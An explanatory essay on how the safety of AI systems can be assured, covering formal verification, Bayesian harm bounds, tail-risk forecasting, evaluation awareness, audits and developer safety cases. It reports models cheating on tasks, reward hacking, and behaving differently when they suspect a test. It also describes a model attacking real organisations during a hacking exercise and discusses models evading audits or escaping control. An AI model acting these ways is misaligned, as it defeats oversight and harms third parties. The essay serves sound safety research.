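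Another commenter was much more hostile, calling the driving rules hopelessly oversimplified and listing slippery roads, obstructions and misread road layouts as causes of crashes. The author replied that conventional safety engineering already deals with braking and that the 2017 paper covers obstructions. The commenter was wrong to say that the rules ignore pedestrians, since one rule mentions children near a school. But the objection that real pedestrians may behave unreasonably still stands, because the proof assumes that they won't.

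A proof that a car never causes collisions could hold even for cars that drive into closed lanes, as those behind Waymo's November recall did. As far as Waymo knew, none of them hit anything there. A specification could also forbid entering a closed lane, but the proof would then have to assume that the car recognises the closure, and failing to recognise closures was one of the faults in Waymo's cars.

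### Modelling bodies and minds

Andrew Dickson, one of the approach's main critics, doubts that anyone can model the physical world well enough for strong guarantees. He points to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified some of its landing software, but they proved only that the program was free of certain design errors, not that the rover would land.

Biology is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a system that would approve a DNA sequence for synthesis only if the risk of harm was below a set limit. Dickson thinks this would require simulating a virus in a human body for years, starting from detailed data about that body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compared what the biological proposals require to a thousand years of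 progress in microbiology.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the framework's co-authors, argues against these critics that a model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. For instance, it may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Formal-methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation. For DNA, a checker would reject a sequence if any protein from the virus could help it enter a human cell, without trying to predict illness. The checker would also reject some useful gene therapies.

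This greatly reduces what has to be modelled, but the model must still include every way a virus can enter a cell. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the surface of cells, so a check that only compares viral proteins with human proteins could miss them. As with bridge engineers' lists of failure mechanisms, an omission is most likely in an unfamiliar case, such as a virus designed to evade the check.

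Dickson also accused the approach's advocates of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that a specification can allow a stated probability of harm. That correction is fair to Dalrymple and colleagues, but Tegmark and Omohundro do write about guaranteeing that an AI never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons.

Two commenters on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* remained unconvinced. One called it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible, and the other asked how anyone would construct one for human psychology. The second objection is harder to answer, because physics limits how far a pedestrian can run in a second, but no comparable limit is known for what a person might do after reading a persuasive message.

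Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if AI becomes able to carry out complicated plans reliably, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This doesn't follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can predict the world well along that one path, while a guarantee has to cover every path. Their stronger point is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, and a formal model at least lets others check them.

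### A bound from a cautious predictor

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different approach that doesn't require a single correct model in advance. A program considers many theories of the world and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each as data arrive. Before the AI acts, the program looks for the most harm that any still-plausible theory predicts, and blocks the action if that harm exceeds a limit.

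Let $P(i)$ be the probability of theory $i$ before any data, $P(i\mid D)$ its probability after data $D$, and $h_i(x)$ the probability of harm that it predicts for an action in situation $x$. A theory counts as plausible if its current probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all the likelier theories. If $i^*$ is the true theory and $\alpha<\delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

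$$h_{i^*}(x)\le\max_{i\text{ plausible}}h_i(x)$$

at all times and in every situation. The proof rests on the fact that misleading data can lower the true theory's probability, but the chance that it ever falls below $\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. If it never falls that far, it stays above $\alpha$ and so remains on the plausible list.

For example, three theories with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% might predict harm with probabilities of 0.1%, 2% and 60%. The average prediction is about 0.9%. With $\alpha=0.05$ the third theory drops out and the bound is 2%. With $\alpha=0.005$ it stays in and the bound is 60%.

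This is a sensible way to treat a boundary condition such as a car's first flooded road. Driving on dry roads gives no evidence about whether floods are harmless or deadly, so the program does not drive into the flood as long as the theory that floods are deadly remains plausible.

The weak point is $P(i^*)$, the prior probability of the true theory. The true theory must be among those considered, and someone has to know roughly what its prior probability was. If it was one in a million and $\delta$ is 5%, $\alpha$ must be below $5\times10^{-8}$. With $\alpha$ that low, the list of plausible theories may include so many strange ones that the program blocks nearly everything.

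Bengio and colleagues saw this even in a toy problem with ten possible actions. One of 1,024 equally likely rules determined the rewards, and a reward that was too high caused an explosion. The theorem's guarantee applies there only if $\alpha$ is below 1/1,024. When $\alpha$ was close to zero, the program rejected almost every action, and when $\alpha$ was close to 1, explosions were frequent. In between, the program did about as well as one that averaged the rules' predictions.

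A simpler bound has also been proved for data drawn independently from one unchanging source. After enough data, it is safe to rely on the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. But the theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough, and it assumes there is no distribution shift.

Bengio and colleagues list six open problems. Researchers would have to limit the program's excessive caution, compute the probabilities efficiently, and find the most cautious plausible theory fast enough to use before each action. They would also need to work with theories that describe only part of the world, and to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into an event that can be assigned a probability. Finally, a neural network would probably estimate the bound, and the AI proposing the actions might learn to exploit the network's errors, much as an attacking program learned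 to exploit KataGo's.

### Approving an AI's changes to itself

An AI system that can modify itself poses a further problem, because evidence about one version may not apply to the next. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) considers a gate that approves or rejects each proposed change. The paper argues that such a gate has a ceiling if it classifies changes as safe or unsafe, but not if it verifies them.

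Let $\delta$ be the share of unsafe changes that the gate accepts, and $T$ the share of safe ones. If safe and unsafe changes differ only in a score, with two overlapping normal distributions $\Delta$ standard deviations apart, the best possible classifier achieves

$$T=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\delta)+\Delta\right).$$

Keeping the total of $\delta$ to 1 over a million steps means a $\delta$ of one in a million at each step. With $\Delta=1$, the total of $T$ is then only about 87. A verifier that accepts half of the safe changes and no unsafe ones has a total $T$ of 500,000 over the same number of steps.

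The verifier starts from a version known to be safe with some margin $m$. If a change of size $s$ reduces that margin by at most $Ls$, every version within a distance $m/L$ of it is safe, and the gate accepts only those versions.

The calculation is correct, but the comparison is misleading, because a gate that accepts every change within a certain distance is itself a classifier, with distance as its score. The theorem assumes that every group of changes that contains safe ones also contains unsafe ones, but the region within $m/L$ contains only safe ones. Once that region is known, a classifier can use it too. The result therefore limits gates that use only ambiguous features, and proof is one good way to find better features. Scrivens accepts that the ceiling doesn't apply when safe and unsafe changes are separable, and that a classifier may succeed within a region verified in advance.

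The totals also count accepted changes but don't measure improvement. All 500,000 could be small variations on the original. To move beyond such variations, the system needs a new starting point with its own evidence of safety.

Scrivens tested the idea on GPT-2, a small, old language model, with 147,456 adjustable parameters. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the starting value of 16.3. Scrivens used sampling to estimate $L$ at 0.168, including a fivefold safety factor. That estimate implies a safe distance of $16.31/0.168\approx97$, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53. All 50 versions sampled within that cap passed, and 8 of 100 sampled beyond it failed.

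Those eight failures mean that the estimate of $L$ is wrong outside the capped region, unless the failing versions were nearly 40 times as far away as the cap. If $L$ were at most 0.168 everywhere, no version within a distance of 97 could fail. The estimate may still hold inside the region, but the direct evidence there is a short track record of 50 samples without a failure. That doesn't prove safety, because at 95% confidence it still allows a failure rate of almost 6%. Scrivens calls the result conditional on $L$, and reports unconditional guarantees for up to 17,408 parameters. Even those guarantees would depend on what counts as safe, and a model can predict text very well while giving dangerous advice.

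### What cheaper proofs leave to be done

AI has changed proof-finding more than any other part of this programme. Finding a proof is a search problem, and splitting the proof into shorter ones makes the search much smaller. If each step has two options, there are about a trillion possible proofs of 40 steps, but only about two million candidates in total for two separate proofs of 20 steps. In early 2025, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* reported that AI's success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. AI systems have since produced machine-checked proofs of research-level mathematics.

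The work of writing proofs is a major obstacle to verifying software. Proving the seL4 kernel correct took far more work than writing it, and even a small change could require a lot of new proof. If AI does most of the proof work, developers can verify many more programs and update the proofs when the code changes.

When proofs are easy to produce, they can also expose bad specifications, as they did in the *Vero* study, and an AI can derive surprising consequences of a specification for a person to judge. But these checks only catch mistakes that show up in the formal text or its consequences. They won't reveal that a real road is icier than the model allows, or that a virus has another way into a cell. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but saw much less sign that it would help with modelling. The framework's defenders reply that AI can draft models and suggest counterexamples while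 people audit the results. That would speed up drafting, but somebody would still have to compare the model with the world.

Progress on world models has been slower. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the framework appeared, has supported this research through its Safeguarded AI programme. In early 2025, supporters of the approach acknowledged that there was still no compelling demonstration, and pointed to ongoing projects funded by ARIA and others. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), learned world models that people can formally analyse are still a vision, though the paper cites methods that measure how much error a simplified model introduces. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, October 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe, because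 errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to dangerous decisions.

The co-author who answered Dickson expects the approach to work best where the science is solid and the behaviour isn't chaotic, as in managing power grids and supply chains. The same co-author considers chatbots a poor fit because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

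## Language models: evidence from tests, use and outside audits

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Further training turns it into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out long tasks on a computer. Companies that build language models have no formal safety specification for them, so they judge them mostly by tests and by experience with earlier models. Testers often have no agreed right answer to compare a model's output with. Lee and colleagues point out that testers may then argue only that the model is no worse than the system it replaces, even if nobody ever certified that system.

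New versions also arrive quickly. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a risk report that covered Claude Opus 4.6. By November it had released Claude Mythos 5.2, with at least five other models in between, so none of them had long to build up a record. Unlike a bridge under a test load, a model can also recognise a test and behave differently because of it.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

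A safety test may use a few thousand queries, while a popular model answers billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to learn more from each test query than a pass or fail.

A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a safe answer a thousand times and a harmful one the next. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability. They can estimate it by sampling many answers, or calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer directly from the model. The elicitation probability measures how close a test came to failure even when nothing failed, as the bending of the timber beam does in ISO's example.

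Most of the risk comes from a few unusually dangerous queries. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for large $n$ it often follows

$$-\ln Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-k}.$$

Jones and colleagues fit $C$ and $k$ to the ten riskiest queries in the test, then extend the curve to the number of queries expected in use.

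Suppose a test has 1,000 queries. One in a hundred has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the riskiest reaches one in 10,000. The number of zeros has fallen from six to four, or by a third, for a tenfold increase in $n$. The formula implies that it keeps falling by a third:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
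| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But over 100,000 queries, the chance of at least one harmful answer is roughly 12%, because many smaller risks add to that of the riskiest query. The forecast is sensitive to the few test queries it is based on. If the riskiest test query had a one in 30,000 chance of producing a harmful answer instead, the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries would fall from one in 60 to about one in 310.

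To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from at most 1,000 of these queries and compared the forecasts with results for much larger sets. They also tested whether different system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a particular job, made it choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The alternative in the last column fits a normal curve to all the test queries, not just the riskiest.

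| Forecast | Typical error, extreme-value method | Typical error, normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest query | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold, from 1,000 tests | 6-fold | 11,000-fold |
| Chance of any harmful answer, from 1,000 tests | 20-fold | 320-fold |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11-fold | 13,000-fold |

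The method is clearly better than the alternative, but a 50-fold error is large. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten. If the 50-fold average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal curve. It did better in a smaller experiment that sampled complete answers, where the typical error for the riskiest query was about 1.5-fold.

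These tests extended the forecasts by at most a factor of 1,000. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend them by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked the curve that far. The experiments on misaligned actions used multiple-choice questions, which may be a poor guide to what an agent does over several hours.

The forecasts also hold only if the queries in use come from the same mix as the test queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes similar forecasts and estimates each query's risk more efficiently, but it relies on the same premise. If a new group of users makes dangerous queries a hundred times as common, the model is as likely to receive one within 10,000 queries as it used to be within a million.

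Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test queries from past use or a small trial release. This would help as long as people keep using the model in much the same way, but not against attackers who adapt their queries to the model, as KataGo's opponents adapted their play. Developers can also use the method to monitor a model after release, because a rise in the highest elicitation probabilities could warn them before a failure occurs.

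### When the model suspects a test

Even queries copied exactly from real use may give the wrong forecast if something else about the test reveals its purpose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

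A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on that possibility. Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring whether it does act, by using tools that read the model's internal activity and having another model judge whether awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures do not show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

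In a small experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs. When the instructions also stated that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made almost no difference (57% without it and 53% with it). The fivefold difference for Fable 5.2 would matter a great deal to anyone relying on a test score, but the experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

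Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests without a single bad action, and the model suspects a test in 960 of them. If suspicion has no effect on its behaviour, the result rules out a failure rate above 0.3% with 95% confidence. If suspicion always prevents the bad action, only the other 40 tests are informative, and they rule out only failure rates above about 7% in situations the model takes to be real. Those 40 may also be unrepresentative, perhaps because they are the scenarios with the least at stake. If the model suspected every test, even a million more such tests could not rule out that it behaves well only when it suspects one.

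The effect could be smaller than this, since a model that often suspects a test in ordinary use would be cautious there too. A developer needs to know how much more often the model suspects a test during testing than in ordinary use, and how much that suspicion changes its behaviour. cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing little or no estimate of the change in behaviour. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that some models can also adjust their answers strategically, by hiding abilities or by appearing more cooperative than they are.

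A model can behave badly even when it suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The exercise had real internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

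In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in a simulation. The model's reasoning often described its targets as simulated, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results for other companies' models, and recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the test as a simulation. That seems right, because the July exercise showed that a model can mistake real people for simulated ones.

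Anthropic still rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as low. It also said that the model's behaviour in real use is harder to predict because the model more often suspects that it is being tested.

### Carlsmith's problem of the first try

Some behaviour is too dangerous to test, even if the model doesn't suspect it is being tested. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Suppose people's safety depends on a very capable AI refusing a real opportunity to escape their control. The only direct test is to give it such an opportunity, and if it escapes, people may be unable to undo the result. Developers therefore have to train and test it on safe inputs and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones.

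A proof load can also break a bridge, but engineers can close the road first, and afterwards they can build another bridge.

Carlsmith thinks untested choices can sometimes be predicted. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him, although the friend has never had a good opportunity. Engineers landed people on the moon on the first attempt. An AI has to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it will actually receive, not on every possible one.

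He thinks AI is harder than these cases, partly because developers may be unable to tell whether an answer is honest, even on safe inputs. Training that rewards undetected cheating could also produce motives that lead to worse behaviour elsewhere. Developers struggle to get the behaviour they want even when they can recognise it. For example, models still give in to jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass their safeguards, although they are capable of refusing. Developers can't test some inputs at all, since nobody can show today's model what the world will be like after some future invention. The AI may also work against the tests, and nobody understands its internal processes well enough to predict its choices from them.

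Fewer tests are also safe to run as models become more capable. AISI's exercise is a small example. Its hacking tests normally included internet access until Mythos 5 used that access against outsiders, and AISI has since changed the practice.

Carlsmith nevertheless expects a lot from behavioural testing. Experiments on people are slow, expensive and limited by ethics, but an experimenter can give the same AI thousands of versions of one situation, find which detail triggers a bad action, and repeat the study after each change in training. He thinks AIs may soon undergo far more testing than people do before taking positions of great trust, but adds that doing better than we do with people might not be enough. Success with one set of dangerous inputs would be evidence that the approach works, but each new, more dangerous set would still be a first try.

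### Repeated audits and gradual release

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a way to develop models without a theory that predicts which ones will be safe. The name comes from the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers would audit a model several times during training, using many methods at once. If they found a warning sign, they would look for its cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. Once a model passed, they would release it gradually, keep monitoring it, and return to training if they found a serious warning sign.

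In an early example, audits of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found reward hacking, which means getting a good score on a task without doing it properly. Anthropic then adjusted the training and partly corrected the problem.

The proposal addresses Carlsmith's problem only if dangerous motives produce signs on safe inputs, or cause recoverable harm before they cause unrecoverable harm. Its author thinks that about six good methods together would detect any severe misalignment in an AI roughly as capable as a human expert. How much better six methods are than one depends on how independent their failures are.

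Suppose each of six audits misses a misaligned model 30% of the time, and a well-aligned model always passes. If the audits fail independently, all six miss a misaligned model about seven times in 10,000. But perhaps 5% of misaligned models share some feature that lets them pass every audit. The last two columns give the chance that a model is misaligned after passing all six.

| Share of training attempts that produce a misaligned model | If audits fail independently | If 5% of misaligned models evade all six |
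|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.07% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 0.7% | 31% |

A long series of failed attempts should therefore make developers trust the eventual success less, because it suggests that their training usually produces misaligned models. According to the essay, developers who keep changing the training until the audits find nothing may also select for a model that evades the audits, and the 5% would then grow. The author thinks a large and varied set of excellent audits might remain reliable through thousands of rounds of such changes, but a set of two or three could fail after a handful.

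One group of researchers can red-team the audits themselves by deliberately building a misaligned model and trying to get it past all of them. If the model passes, the audits have a gap. Catching it is weaker evidence that the audits work, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

Monitoring after release is meant to catch what the audits miss. One AI can review another's actions and the written reasoning it uses to plan them, but UK AISI's pre-release testing indicates that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Gradual release also justifies only limited further use, as with driverless cars.

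The essay's author acknowledges that the approach gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety. The author also expects it to fail for systems that are far better than people at reasoning about AI safety, because such systems might evade audits in ways no human tester would think of, but hopes that earlier, safer models will have helped find a better approach by then.

### A developer's safety case and its weakest step

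A safety case is meant to bring such evidence together. Tests in which a model behaves well might support a claim that it will not sabotage its developer's research, but only with an argument that the tests resemble the real opportunities for sabotage it will have.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes such a case about misalignment in high-stakes settings. It makes eight main claims, including that the models probably have no strong abilities they could use covertly, that the problems Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment that remains unknown is very unlikely. It also claims that safeguards would probably limit the damage from misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. An error in one claim need not be disastrous if the others hold.

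The claim about pervasive misalignment has four supports, and Anthropic states how unlikely each one makes it:

| Support | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| Experience with its earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experience with deliberately adversarial training processes | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training these models actually received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |
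| All four together | Very unlikely |

The step to the last row is the weakest inference in the argument because it depends on the four supports being largely independent. Anthropic knows how well its earlier models behaved largely from the same general kind of assessments and monitoring. If a model can look well aligned by recognising tests, both the old assessments and the new one could be wrong for the same reason. The report lists as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than Anthropic believes.

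For example, suppose someone starts with even odds that a model has such a hidden problem, and each support cuts the odds to a fifth. Four independent supports bring the probability down to 0.16%. If they overlap so much that they amount to two, it is 3.8%, about 24 times as high. These numbers are only illustrative, but "very unlikely" could describe 0.16% much better than 3.8%.

Anthropic relied on the same step again in November. Its system card for Mythos 5.2, the document that accompanies a new model, argued from the differences between that model and earlier ones. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic accepted that greater capabilities had weakened the support from alignment assessment but kept its conclusion because it considered the remaining evidence sufficient. That reasoning is sound only if greater capabilities haven't weakened the remaining evidence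 too. thezvi agrees that the risk is still low but worries that arguing from one small change to the next could keep an old argument in use for too long. NASA approved a series of shuttle flights using a similar chain of arguments from small changes.

Anthropic has changed its conclusion about risk in response to unfavorable evidence. In April 2026 it rated the overall risk from an earlier model, Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and disclosed errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. In August it raised its rating to "low" for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in hacking evaluations.

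### What outside reviewers and auditors can attest

METR, a research organisation that assesses AI risks, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's reports. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the February claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. The conclusion could still be true, so an outsider should judge it separately from the argument for it.

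The quality of a review also depends on access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Such a review can find a bad inference, but it can't establish that Anthropic ran the tests as described.

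METR had much more non-public data for its review of the August section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, four days before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which shows that even a thorough outside review can be out of date within days.

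thezvi describes the threshold as a doubling of the speed of Anthropic's AI research, and cites an estimate of 1.88 times with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. An estimate like that can't show that the true figure is below 2. Anthropic announced the day after releasing Mythos 5.2 that it had met the threshold, on the basis of what it expected from future models.

Anthropic invited these reviews and doesn't have to wait for a regulator to ask for more. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of its governance, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

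Outside audits are now becoming more common. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the US government. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that it promises four layers of controls and audits, including internal evaluations, audits by an external firm and reviews by each company's board. On 3 December the White House announced dates for some of this, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

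| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that monitor alignment in critical areas |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

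These are mainly commitments about process. An auditor could confirm that a company tested the version it released, that its monitoring covered all the traffic it was meant to cover, and that incident reports reached the board. Such checks can find serious failures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a safeguard that was missing from contractors' conversations for about eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Testing the model's behaviour with the filters on would not have revealed the gap, but an auditor comparing the list of safeguards with the traffic they covered could have found it.

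A company can also follow every procedure and still release a model that behaves badly in some new situation. Aviation's software standard has the same limit. One purpose of the companies' controls is "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which concerns behaviour. To certify that a model meets this aim, an auditor would need a definition of "unexpected", a stated operating domain and evidence about situations the tests left out. Dates for hiring an auditor and adopting internal standards do not provide any of these.

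An auditor could attest to a narrower claim about behaviour, such as that a named version took no unauthorised action in 2,000 specified tests, and report how often that version appeared to suspect it was being tested. The finding would apply only to that version, so its successor would need new tests. An audit of the company's process could remain useful for longer, provided the company kept following the process.
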